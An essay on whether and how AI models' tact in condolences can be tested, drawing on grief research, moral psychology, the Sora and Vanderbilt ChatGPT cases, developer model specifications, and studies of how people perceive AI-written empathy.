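Three of the interviewees had grieved for pets and found it hard to talk about. Judith's father believed that "a man in his 60s would never grieve a dog". Nobody had criticised Jerry for mourning his pet, but he expected people to judge him and kept quiet. The grief researcher Kenneth Doka coined the term disenfranchised grief for grief that others do not acknowledge or treat as legitimate. *Chronic pain and unrecognized grief* lists several causes: other people may not recognise the relationship or the loss, the mourner may belong to a marginalised group, or the loss may carry a stigma.

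Unrecognised relationships can leave people with no guidance. In *Death of an Ex-Spouse*, Tullis (2017) recounts learning of her former husband's death by text message and describes expectations in such cases as "fraught with uncertainty". According to *How Funerals Accomplish Family*, people today judge grief by two standards, formal kinship and personal attachment. A divorced wife has little claim to condolences based on kinship, but her attachment may give her a stronger claim than her former husband's brothers. After a miscarriage, the loss itself may go unrecognised, and *Further Hierarchies of Loss* cites research on the lack of a cultural script for expressing grief at the end of a pregnancy.

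This is hard for the surveyors to answer. Suppose a tester asked men like Judith's father whether a man of 65 may weep over his dog. Their ratings would be low. A model that matched them perfectly would have learned the norm correctly, and would fail Jerry as a result, because it would steer him towards saying nothing. A tactful friend would ask him what the dog was like.

A surveyor could reply that the tester asked the wrong question. People who disapprove of weeping over a dog may still think one should be kind to a man who does, and a survey could also ask about that. Silence can also come from knowing too few norms. Jayne did not know how long families usually wait before putting up a gravestone, or whether everyone has one, and felt unable to pursue the subject of her mother's stone with her father. Dayes and colleagues describe a cycle in which people don't talk about death, so they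 never learn what is usual or what to say, which keeps them from talking about it. A plain list of local customs might have broken the cycle for Jayne.

### The same words from a boss or a brother

In *Your spouse needs professional help*, Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to include relationships in a test. They collected 12,236 judgements of whether a message was appropriate in one of 49 relationships, such as parent to child or patient to doctor. Annotators first decided whether anyone would plausibly say the message in that relationship, and then whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

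Some of the messages could easily follow a death, although none was specifically about mourning. The annotators accepted "You need to get out more" from a friend or parent but not from a complete stranger. They accepted "I'm afraid you're right. But it's also time to move on" from a boss or sibling but not from a student speaking to a teacher.

The researchers then trained language models to predict the judgements. The best reached an F1 score of 0.70, which combines the share of flagged messages that were inappropriate (67%) with the share of inappropriate messages that the model caught (74%). Random guessing scored 0.40. A commercial toxicity filter scored 0.16, because hardly any of the messages were rude in themselves. Far more capable models have appeared since, so 0.70 is a starting point and a poor guide to what is possible now.

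The team ran their best model on 47,801 lines of film dialogue to estimate how often the speakers' relationship affects whether a line is appropriate. Of the lines the model classified as appropriate between the original speakers, it classified roughly 19% as inappropriate in a different relationship. The model tended to flag too many lines, so the true share for these lines could be lower. But many lines of film dialogue could pass between almost anyone, and condolences may well depend more on who is speaking.

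Another result supports the idea that tact is hard to reduce to general rules. When the researchers left all family relationships out of the training data, the model did poorly on those relationships, even though it had seen others with a similar imbalance of power, such as teacher and student. Whatever it had learned about power did not carry over to parents and children.

Even so, a surveyor can add a relationship label such as "sibling" to the grid as another column, and the annotators filled that column in. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out culture, setting and the history between the two speakers, and the brother at the graveside relies on that history.

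### Scoring a skill without writing its rules

A tester can accept that nobody will ever write down the rules of tact and still propose to measure it. Conservatoires choose violinists by audition, though no jury could list everything that makes a phrase musical. Medical schools test students by having them break bad news to an actor playing the patient while an examiner marks them.

The 2026 paper by Leibo and colleagues gives a good example of skill without stated principles. Expert bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The Hadza nevertheless get most of their meat by hunting with these bows. An outsider can score a bow by whether it works, without understanding how the maker thinks.

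A condolence has no such plain result, since the mourner may thank the sender out of politeness and never write again. So the tester needs judges, perhaps hospice chaplains or people from the mourner's community who have been through a similar loss. They would read a mourner's message with several replies and choose the best, and the tester would keep the clear cases as examples for marking new replies. The judges would also need to know whether to act like voters, who express their own preferences, or like jurors, who apply a standard they have been given, a distinction drawn by Leibo and colleagues. For tact, the jurors' standard would consist largely of those examples.

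All of this depends on the judges agreeing when they work separately. If one chaplain gives a reply five out of five and another gives it two, the model's score depends on which of them marked it. Jurgens and colleagues provide a little evidence on how far judges of tact agree. Two of their annotators rated the same 71 messages, and their agreement on appropriateness was only 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the two went through their differences, they found that many were about what a message meant. After they settled the meanings and revised their ratings, agreement rose to 0.92.

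That is encouraging, but these were two people, both authors of the study, who had already discussed their standards and then changed their answers after talking. The cause of their disagreement is also a problem for a test of tact. If a tester settles the meaning of a mourner's message beforehand by telling the judges and the model more about her, the judges will probably agree more often. But working out what she means is a large part of tact, and a model that has been told no longer has to do it.

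## Is bad taste a kind of harm?

Two hospice chaplains may both give a model's reply to a widow one out of five, but for different reasons. One thinks the reply would hurt her. The other expects her to shrug it off but thinks nobody should write to a widow like that. If low marks for bad taste always reflected a worry about hurting someone, testers could score decorum as part of harmlessness and wouldn't need a separate scale.

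Treating bad taste as a kind of harm would be convenient, because developers already test for harmlessness. But "harm" would then have to cover small hurts, and perhaps insults to the dead. A tester who uses a narrower definition will pass a crass reply as long as it contains nothing dangerous or abusive.

### Seeing a victim in every wrong

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people judge an act immoral when they perceive harm in it. People compare the act to a mental template in which someone acts on purpose and causes damage to a vulnerable victim, and the closer the match, the more strongly they condemn the act. Breaking a norm and arousing bad feelings also add to the condemnation, but if people perceive no harm, they tend to find the act odd or rude rather than immoral.

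The theory has to explain why people condemn acts that hurt nobody. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward asked people about acts with no obvious victim, including sex with a corpse. Those who had to answer quickly saw more of a victim than those who had time to think. This counts against the idea that people feel disgust first and invent a victim afterwards to justify it, since inventing one should take time.

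If Gray is right, a mourner who glares at a man for laughing during the eulogy already sees the laughter as hurting someone, whether the widow or the dead man. Bereaved people give more direct evidence of harm when they complain about remarks such as "It was God's will". A developer who counts distress as harm has good reason to count these remarks as harmful.

However, Schein and Gray treat harm as a matter of the observer's perception. If a rater's impression that someone suffers is enough to establish harm, a test of harm becomes hard to distinguish from a test of disapproval, and it is difficult to imagine a result that would count against the theory. The theory also concerns only judgments of immorality. Someone who winces at a clumsy condolence may not think it immoral, and then the theory gives no reason to expect them to perceive a victim. It therefore makes decorum part of harmlessness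 only where people regard a breach of decorum as morally wrong.

### Would it be wrong in another country?

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones by asking whether an act would still be wrong in a place with different rules, or if the people in charge allowed it. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) summarises the method. Children say that hitting would still be wrong. They say that a boy who breaks his school's uniform rule also does wrong, but that his clothes would be fine at another school. Turiel calls the rule against hitting moral, because the harm is part of the act, and the uniform rule conventional.

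Much of decorum looks conventional by this test. Mourners wear black at an English funeral and white at a traditional Hindu one, and few people who follow one custom think the other is morally wrong. Stealing from the collection plate is wrong at both. On this view, a model needs local knowledge to say what a mourner should wear and an understanding of harm to recognize that the theft is wrong, so a single score would mix two different abilities.

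Turiel himself pointed out that wearing a bikini to a funeral is more than a breach of convention. The dress code is arbitrary, but once it exists, everyone present will see the bikini as disrespectful and the family will be hurt. Defenders of a single harm score can make the same argument about nearly any public breach of mourning etiquette.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged the distinction with evidence from Bhubaneswar, India, where they found that people treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations. One rule, which Americans saw as an arbitrary custom, forbade widows to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people in Bhubaneswar believe fish arouses a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Given that belief, the rule prevents harm, and Indians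 and Americans might agree that offending one's husband is wrong.

This reply saves the theory but makes testing harder. A model can know the rule about fish without knowing whether a particular family regards breaking it as bad manners or as an injury to the dead. And if injuries to spirits count as harm, an outsider can no longer check whether harm has occurred.

Other critics found cases in which the signs of a moral judgement didn't match the presence of harm. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked about a dinner guest who spits into his glass before drinking from it. People tended to say this was wrong even if the host had allowed it, although it harmed nobody. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) found the reverse in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, which described an officer whipping a drunken sailor. People were much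 readier to accept this on a ship 300 years ago, when whipping was customary, than on a modern one. A defender of Turiel could say that the old whipping seems less unjust because the sailor knew the rules. Even so, a tester can't assume that people will treat a rule of mourning as mere custom just because breaking it harms nobody.

### A promise to a dying mother

Haidt, Koller and Dias designed their study to separate offensiveness from harm. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults aged 19 to 26 and half children aged 10 to 12. In each city, half of each age group came from richer backgrounds and half from poorer ones. The richer adults were all university students.

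The interviewers told stories about acts that were offensive but apparently harmless. For instance, a woman cuts up her national flag to clean the bathroom, and a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In a story about mourning, a dying woman asks her son to visit her grave every week. He promises he will because he loves her very much, but after her death he is too busy and doesn't go.

After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the respondent and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. The interviewer then asked a question like Turiel's: if people in one country do this often and people in another never do, are both customs all right, or is one of them bad?

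| Adults | One of the two customs is bad | The son should be stopped or punished |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 87% | 57% |
| Recife, students | 28% | 7% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 53% | 23% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 23% | 7% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 40% | 20% |
| Philadelphia, students | 20% | 3% |

Few of these adults saw a victim. About 11% said the broken promise might hurt someone other than the son, usually the mother's spirit, and 23% said the son might hurt himself, mostly through guilt. Across all the stories, poorer adults condemned the act as universally wrong in 63% to 70% of cases, depending on the city, and students did so in 14% to 29%. The gap remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the cases in which the respondent said the act was bothersome and hurt nobody.

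Haidt and colleagues also checked whether being bothered by an act or seeing a victim in it better predicted moral condemnation. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether respondents were bothered matched their answer about foreign customs 70% of the time, and whether they saw a victim matched it only 56% of the time. In the more permissive groups, the figures were 55% for being bothered and 66% for seeing a victim. The idea that wrongness is about harm therefore described the students fairly well, and most other people less well.

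Gray could reply that people think before answering an interviewer, and that a respondent who says "nobody" may still have sensed a victim. This is a fair objection to the study's method, but it doesn't explain why social class strongly affected people's verdicts but had little effect on how many victims they named.

The grave story has its own problems as evidence about mourning. It was one of the mildest stories, and only 37% of adults said it would bother them. The most common reason for condemning the son was that he had broken his promise, which might have been just as bad if the promise had nothing to do with death. Haidt and colleagues also chose only private acts, because Turiel's bikini example had shown that public offences hurt other people. But decorum is mostly conduct in company, so the results are more relevant to neglected graves than to behaviour at a burial.

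In a later summary on his website, Haidt writes that moral judgements varied much more between social classes than between Brazil and the United States. A developer who hires graduates in six countries to judge condolences may therefore get six groups of raters who think alike. These raters may treat something as a matter of taste when their less educated neighbours consider it a sin.

### What the living owe a corpse

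The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished offence from harm for legal purposes. He defined harming people as setting back their interests, for example by robbing or injuring them. Mistreating a corpse in private harms nobody in this sense, because the only interest at stake is in not being offended. Feinberg argued that the state should not punish such acts merely because people consider them sinful.

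In *Offense to Others* (1985), Joel Feinberg asks readers to imagine a bus ride on which they can't easily leave their seats. A party of mourners gets on with a coffin, breaks it open and smashes the dead man's face with hammers. Nobody has robbed or injured the passengers, and they will recover, but Feinberg accepts that the law may sometimes forbid conduct like this. He weighs how intense and lasting the offence is, and how easily people could avoid it, against how much the conduct matters to those who engage in it and whether they could do it elsewhere. He classes mistreatment of the dead as profound offence, which people feel even when they only hear about the act.

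A tester could borrow this approach and score offence on its own scale. A crude joke about a dead politician would score lower in a comedian's private notes than in a message to the politician's widow. The tester could still record the offence in the notes without claiming that they harmed anyone.

But Feinberg also believed that some interests outlive the person who had them. The mother in the grave story, who asked for weekly visits, had an interest in her son keeping his word. On this view, he sets that interest back when he stays away, even though she will never know, so she may be a victim by Feinberg's own definition of harm.

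Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, defended mourning rites without arguing that they affect the dead. He describes mourners who bury a carriage but take the horses home, and who put a zither in the grave without tuning it, knowing that the dead man will neither drive nor play. He writes that educated people understand sacrifice as a human practice, while the common people think it serves the spirits. He condemns those who are generous to the living and stingy with the dead, because they respect people who are aware and neglect them once they are not.

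That complaint is hard to restate in terms of harm, since neglecting the dead is shameful precisely because they are unaware of it. But Xunzi also gives reasons that a harm theorist would accept. Some people would forget by evening a parent who died that morning, and others would grieve without end, so the rites prolong mourning for the first group and end it for the second. If regulating grief were the only purpose of the rites, a pill that did the same would make the funeral unnecessary. Xunzi would presumably reject the pill, because people who took it would still have buried their parent carelessly.

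### Four replies to the bereaved

Anyone who separates decorum from harmlessness should be able to give examples of each without the other.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitting** | A short letter to a widow that recalls a kindness her husband did | An equally graceful letter in which a swindler asks her to settle a debt her husband never owed |
| **Unfit** | A cheerful bulleted list of tips, sent to a woman whose husband died yesterday | A jokey reply telling a grieving diabetic to skip his insulin until after the funeral |

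The swindler's letter is the easiest case. Every sentence of condolence in it may deserve full marks from a rater who judges only the tone. To refuse to write it, a model has to notice that the debt is false, which has nothing to do with manners.

The cheerful list is more open to dispute, because a defender of the single score will say that it hurts people. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that her husband died yesterday and asks what she has to do this week. The chatbot replies with an accurate list that has a rocket emoji at the top and "You've got this!" at the bottom. She might cry, and if distress counts as harm, the list has then harmed her. She might instead be grateful for the reminder to register the death and not notice the rocket. Or her phone might lose its connection, so she never reads the reply. The list is equally unsuitable in all three cases, but it distresses her only in the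 first.

Every benchmark is like the lost connection, because its widows are invented and no reply in it harms anyone. A rater who marks a reply as harmful is estimating what it would do to real people. This is the best argument for the single score. The list would hurt some widows, so it carries a risk of harm, and the lower left corner of the table is not quite free of that risk.

Harm and decorum scores can still differ a great deal. Suppose one widow in ten would be hurt by the list and the other nine would just find it strange. The average hurt is small, and a tester who also checks whether models help with poisons would hardly notice it. But all ten widows might agree that the list is an inappropriate reply. It would then score close to a good letter on harm but near the bottom on decorum.

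Some requests are very unlikely to hurt anyone living. For example, suppose a man asks a chatbot for a mocking limerick about a neighbour who died last week and had no family, then reads it alone and deletes it. Some people will see nothing wrong with this. Those who call the limerick disrespectful will find it hard to name a victim, unless, like Feinberg, they think the neighbour's interest in his good name survived him.

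Testers can measure how far ratings of fit and hurt diverge without first deciding whether bad taste is a kind of harm. One group of raters would judge how fitting each reply is, and a different group would judge how much it would hurt the person who receives it, so that neither judgement influences the other. The test should include private cases like the limerick. If the ratings of hurt predict the ratings of fit almost perfectly, a second scale adds little. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 90 societies, gives some reason to expect that they won't. It found that tolerance of vulgar behaviour and tolerance of inconsiderate behaviour did not rise together, and a single harm score would be unlikely to capture both.

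### Martin Luther King on Sora

A real case of this dispute arose in October 2025, just after OpenAI released an app for its video generator, Sora. Users needed a living person's consent to use their likeness but could freely depict "historical figures", and they soon made videos of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and Bernice King made the same request about videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. Some of the King videos showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

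On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him at the estate's request, after users had made disrespectful ones. OpenAI would also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask it to block the use of those figures' likenesses.

The daughters' distress is enough to make the videos harmful on a broad definition, and the monkey noises are also a racist insult to living people. But distress doesn't seem to be the whole objection. Even if King's children had never seen the videos, many viewers would still have thought that nobody should treat him that way. Some would have thought so because he could no longer object, a reason Xunzi would have recognised.

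OpenAI avoided deciding whether bad taste is a harm by treating the problem as one of control. It acknowledged free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said public figures and their families should decide how others use their likenesses. This rule is easier to apply than a standard of taste, because the company only has to check who represents the estate, without judging the video. But it sometimes protects the wrong things. An estate can block a respectful classroom film, and nobody can make a request for a dead person who has no estate. A pause on all depictions of King stops the videos of him making monkey noises, but it also stops faithful readings of his speech.

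### Where the developers put tone

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and how those documents are organized shows roughly where each company thinks tact belongs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of its Model Spec released on 29 October 2026 rests on five values, one of which is "harm minimization". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI understands this as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Following social norms belongs to a separate value, care, as does attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

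That makes decorum distinct from harmlessness in principle, but the two overlap in practice, since it was foreseeable that the rocket emoji would make Anna cry. The difference matters most when a user wants to break the rules of taste. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A son who wants a filthy joke for his father's eulogy, because his father would have loved it, can ask for one if solemnity is a default, but he couldn't if OpenAI treated bad taste as harm and set a firm limit on it.

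The 2025 versions of the Spec separated the two more visibly. OpenAI explained at the time that a section called "Stay in bounds" was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. Guidance on the model's manner came under headings such as "Use appropriate style". The 2026 revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that it also removed or played down kindness and an instruction to "love humanity", which he thinks were never matters of style. His objection applies to condolences too, because a developer who treats warmth as a matter of style may remove it along with advice about bullet points.

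OpenAI has also treated bullet points and distress as separate problems in its products. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the reduction in "bullet-heavy responses" in a May 2026 update as an improvement in style. For an October 2025 update to help the model recognise and support people in distress, OpenAI took advice from mental health experts and reported the results as safety evaluations in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Anna's message falls somewhere between the two, because she is grieving but not in danger. The list might pass a safety evaluation, and a general test of style might not include any messages from widows. In the release notes for March 2026, OpenAI conceded that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

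*Claude's Constitution* describes the character Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have, and deliberately uses human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Mowshowitz sees this emphasis on character as the main contrast with the Spec, which he reads as a set of rules for action. The constitution discusses avoiding harm separately, but one of its clearest statements about tact comes under honesty, where Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and phrase it compassionately, but may not mislead.

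For the bereaved, whether a model may lie to spare them pain can matter more than the boundary between taste and harm. Suppose a widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier, and she probably would have. If the only aim were to spare him pain, a kind lie might score best. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude may not lie, but it can choose what to tell him first, perhaps that her symptoms would have looked like indigestion to almost anyone.

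## The case that a machine should not offer condolences

Some people will think that software has no business consoling the widower, however carefully Claude words its answer. They object to the speaker, so better wording would not satisfy them. The same objection can apply to a person. A man who had bullied a colleague for years should not give the eulogy at her funeral, even if every word of it is kind and true. If the objection holds for all machines, a tester who scores only wording will give high marks to condolences that no machine should have offered.

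### The Vanderbilt email

On 13 February 2023, a gunman killed three students and injured five at Michigan State University. Three days later, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, emailed students about the shooting. The email, signed by two deans and a graduate student, described "the recent Michigan shootings" as a tragic reminder to take care of one another, then discussed ways to make the campus more inclusive. *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that a line in small print just above the signatures read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023".

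Some of the complaints concerned faults in the text that an editor could have fixed quickly. The email referred to several shootings when there had been only one. In the student newspaper article *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, Perrotta (2023) noted that the email mentioned Peabody once and otherwise contained nothing specific to Vanderbilt. It also named nobody whom students could contact for support, according to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*.

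Other complaints would still have applied after the editing. Samuel Lu, a second-year student, found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't taken the time to put real thoughts and feelings into words. Joseph Sexton, in his final year, said it felt wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel".

Nicole Joseph, the associate dean who had signed first, apologised the next day. She wrote that her office still believed in the email's message of inclusivity, but that using ChatGPT to address a community "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. Camilla Benbow, the dean of the college, told CBS News that the email had skipped the usual review (*Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*). Both deans who had signed it stepped back from the office during an investigation.

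The case can't show how much authorship mattered by itself, because students read the vague text and the line about ChatGPT together. Jackson Davis, another student, thought that universities issued "milquetoast, mealymouthed statements" after every crisis, so he might also have disliked an email that a dean wrote without ChatGPT.

### What a condolence is worth

A condolence mainly shows a widow that somebody stopped to think about her and is sorry. The case against machine condolences rests on that attention and sorrow.

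A condolence letter is evidence of attention because it takes time to write. If software can produce an equally good letter in five seconds, a good letter no longer shows that anyone spent an evening on it, and people who write their own get less credit. The effort may also matter for its own sake. One Foot Tsunami's *Don’t Let A.I. Write a Eulogy* (2026) quotes the writer Dan Brooks, whose friend became convinced during a funeral that AI had written the eulogy and felt he had heard "a computer save a man from thinking about his dead friend". Brooks adds that he doesn't want friendships to become more efficient, for the same reason he doesn't want a robot to pet his dog.

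In lectures he gave in 1955, the philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some sentences perform an act, and that such an act can fail in different ways. Someone who says "I condole with you" without feeling any sympathy has condoled insincerely. But a passer-by who grabs the bottle at a launch and announces a name hasn't named the ship, because he was not appointed to do it. Applied to the argument from sorrow, this means a chatbot's "I'm so sorry" is an insincere condolence on a mild view, and not a condolence on a stricter one, which holds that only someone who could share the grief can offer one. Better wording doesn't help on either view, and may do harm by giving a more convincing impression of sorrow.

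People do accept condolences that have feeling or effort but not both. A friend who texts "so sorry, thinking of you" from a bus stop takes ten seconds but means it, and a company secretary who copies out forty letters by hand takes trouble over people she never met. A chatbot offering condolences on its own behalf gives up nothing to write them, and nobody has shown that it feels any sorrow.

### The same words under two labels

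Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, tested whether people respond differently to AI-written replies when they are told a human wrote them. In nine studies, 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to emotional situations in their own lives. The researchers attributed some replies to a human and others to an AI. Participants rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

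In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Those who thought the reply came from another participant rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who thought it came from an AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations.

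Zhao also asked separately about understanding, sharing the feeling and caring. The label made a clear difference to the answers about sharing and caring, but the difference for understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. This fits the argument from sorrow, since people may believe that a machine has understood them and still doubt that it cares.

These experiments show that the speaker matters, but the effect is modest. The "human" was a stranger, and the experiments did not specifically recruit bereaved people. A mourner might also find a chatbot's reply less empathic than a person's and still be glad to have it, so a lower rating doesn't mean the chatbot should not have replied.

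In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI replies with replies written by humans and rated the AI's as more compassionate, even when they knew which was which. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because the replies differed in wording as well as label, and the AI's wording was good enough to outweigh any penalty for its source.

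People don't always choose the kind of reply they rate higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger et al., 2026), participants could choose a reply from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time across four studies, according to *The AI empathy paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. A benchmark that collects only ratings would miss this preference.

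### A friend who had help

In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) ran the experiment closest to a condolence. They showed 120 people a warm printed note, signed by a friend called Roberta, that a woman called Anna had received in hospital with flowers. Half read that Anna was terminally ill and half that she had just had a baby. Participants rated the note from 1 to 5, learned who had really written it, and rated it again.

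| Who wrote the note | Authenticity, before and after | Respect, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83, then 4.35 | 4.42, then 4.22 |
| ChatGPT, at Roberta's request | 3.78, then 2.08 | 4.42, then 3.40 |
| The florist, at Roberta's request | 3.80, then 2.15 | 4.35, then 3.60 |

The florist did almost as badly as ChatGPT, despite being human and presumably capable of sorrow. ScienceBlog reports a similar finding, in which participants thought a fictional friend called Taylor was less committed to the friendship after getting help with a message, whether from AI or from another person. So when a friend signs the message, most of the offence seems to come from delegating the writing rather than from using a machine. Participants may also have felt misled, because they first thought the words were Roberta's own. However, in a follow-up with only 40 people, those who read that Anna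 was dying rated the florist's note as more authentic than ChatGPT's.

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies of 3,935 Britons, covering tasks including love letters, apologies and wedding vows. For personal messages like these, people thought less of the sender even if he or she had given good reasons for using AI, admitted it and finished the text personally.

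Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 Japanese readers texts written entirely by AI, but told them that AI's share of the writing or editing ranged from none to all. The larger the stated share, the less caring and trustworthy the author seemed. Ratings fell further for personal letters, including one to a friend in hospital, than for factual writing, but this extra drop did not reliably grow with the share. The recipient of a condolence letter may therefore mind even light help from AI. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after being told that AI had contributed 10% of it.

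### What mourners and senders get from it

Some mourners have nobody better to turn to. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who talk to chatbots that imitate someone who has died. One had told a friend how she felt about losing her grandfather, and the friend said, "What's done is done, you have to move forward." Others were afraid of exhausting the people around them. All 26 had kept using the chatbots for at least a month, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried one once and were put off. Still, it would be hard to defend a rule against machine condolences as respect for these users' grief if it left them with only a dismissive friend.

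*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) notes that many people who use AI for emotional support do so because they lack access to a person. If its main finding, stated in the title, holds for grief, it supports a chatbot offering condolences to a mourner who opens it at three in the morning, but not a bank sending her an automated condolence.

A mourner can also welcome a chatbot as a listener without accepting everything it says. *Afterglow* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), a study of pet memorials, uses "relational authority" to mean a speaker's standing to comfort, judge, intervene or ask for attention. It points out that honestly labelling a chatbot as AI doesn't necessarily limit that standing. A labelled chatbot can help a woman talk about the dog she had put down, but it is in no position to tell her that the dog forgives her.

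AI can help people draft condolences. Users in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) mostly described AI as putting feelings they already had into words. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants took another person's use of AI advice as a sign of effort. One nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A widow might feel the same about a letter from a shy neighbour who spent an hour with a chatbot finding words for his one memory of her husband. She might not if a neighbour had pasted in the first result unread, even if the two letters were identical.

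Radu (2026) argues in *When Is Emotion “Real”?* that sympathy cards are a precedent for AI condolences, which may become just as ordinary. Strangers write the cards, companies print them by the million, and mourners accept them. But everyone can see that a card is preprinted. According to *Using AI for Heartfelt Messages Triggers Self-Guilt*, people felt guilty about sending AI-written messages as their own but felt no guilt about sending preprinted cards.

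Human effort doesn't guarantee comfort either. In the trial described in *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families*, intensive-care doctors wrote to relatives by hand within a day of the death, naming the patient, acknowledging the relative, offering help and expressing sympathy. A later paper, *Implementation and Delivery of a Comprehensive Bereavement Program in Pediatric Palliative Oncology*, sums up the evidence: an intensive-care letter alone did not reduce grief symptoms and may have worsened them, whereas a letter to cancer patients' families that offered a consultation reduced them. This weakens the claim that personal effort is what consoles people, though it doesn't make the doctors' letters improper.

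### What a test has to record

Take the sentence "I was heartbroken to hear about your father." Whether it is honest depends on whom the model is writing for.

| The model's role | Who is supposed to be heartbroken | What a rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It speaks for itself | The model | Whether it should claim a feeling at all |
| It drafts for a person | The sender | Whether the sender feels this, and will read and change the draft |
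| It writes for an institution | Possibly nobody | Who signs, and whether that person knew the father |

The test item should also state whether the reader knows that AI was involved. The Vanderbilt students knew only because the office told them. In two experiments described on the University of Michigan's website, Molnar and Zhu showed over 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages such as an emailed apology. Without a label, most didn't consider that AI might have written them, but those who knew judged the sender more harshly.

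Testers can't leave disclosure to the sender's judgement. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that when writers had used AI without much intention, readers thought disclosure was more necessary, while writers thought it was less necessary.

One message yields six test items, because the model can write it in any of three roles and the reader may or may not know that a model wrote it. A different group of raters should judge each item. Besides rating the wording, raters need the option of answering that the model should not have written the message. If they choose this option when a chatbot, speaking for itself, writes "I'm heartbroken", but not when it writes "That's a terrible loss. What was he like?", they object to the false claim of feeling, which a developer can train out of the model. If they choose it for both, they object to the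 model being the speaker, which rewording can't fix.

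## How far people agree about mourning

Even when a tester has specified who is speaking to the mourner, raters' judgments of whether the words fit depend partly on where they learned to mourn. Chinese speakers often comfort the bereaved with *jié āi shùn biàn*, which means roughly "restrain your grief and accept the change". The phrase goes back to the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic. A rater in Chengdu would probably find it correct, if a little stiff, while a rater in Chicago who saw only the English translation might mark it as cruel.

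How much of mourning varies like this is an empirical question, but the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies covers only ordinary acts at a funeral, such as eating and flirting. Evidence about bodies, tears and condolences has to come from anthropologists' field reports, interviews and greeting cards.

### Bodies, tears and names

In *Not just dead meat*, White, Marin and Fessler compared funeral rites in 57 cultures to find out which customs recur. They began with a standard sample of 60, designed to represent the world's cultures with as few historical ties between them as possible, and dropped three for lack of information. Student assistants copied descriptions of each rite from anthropologists' field reports. Other assistants coded whether relatives saw the body, whether they touched it and how intimately.

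Relatives saw the body in 53 of the 57 cultures (93%) and touched it in 51 (89.5%). The contact was usually moderate, such as washing, dressing or kissing the dead person. The intimacy of the contact did not differ significantly between world regions, which White and colleagues take as a sign that many societies developed the custom independently. They suggest that handling a cold, unresponsive body convinces relatives that the person is dead and so shortens their grief. The comparison can't test this idea because it did not measure how the mourners fared.

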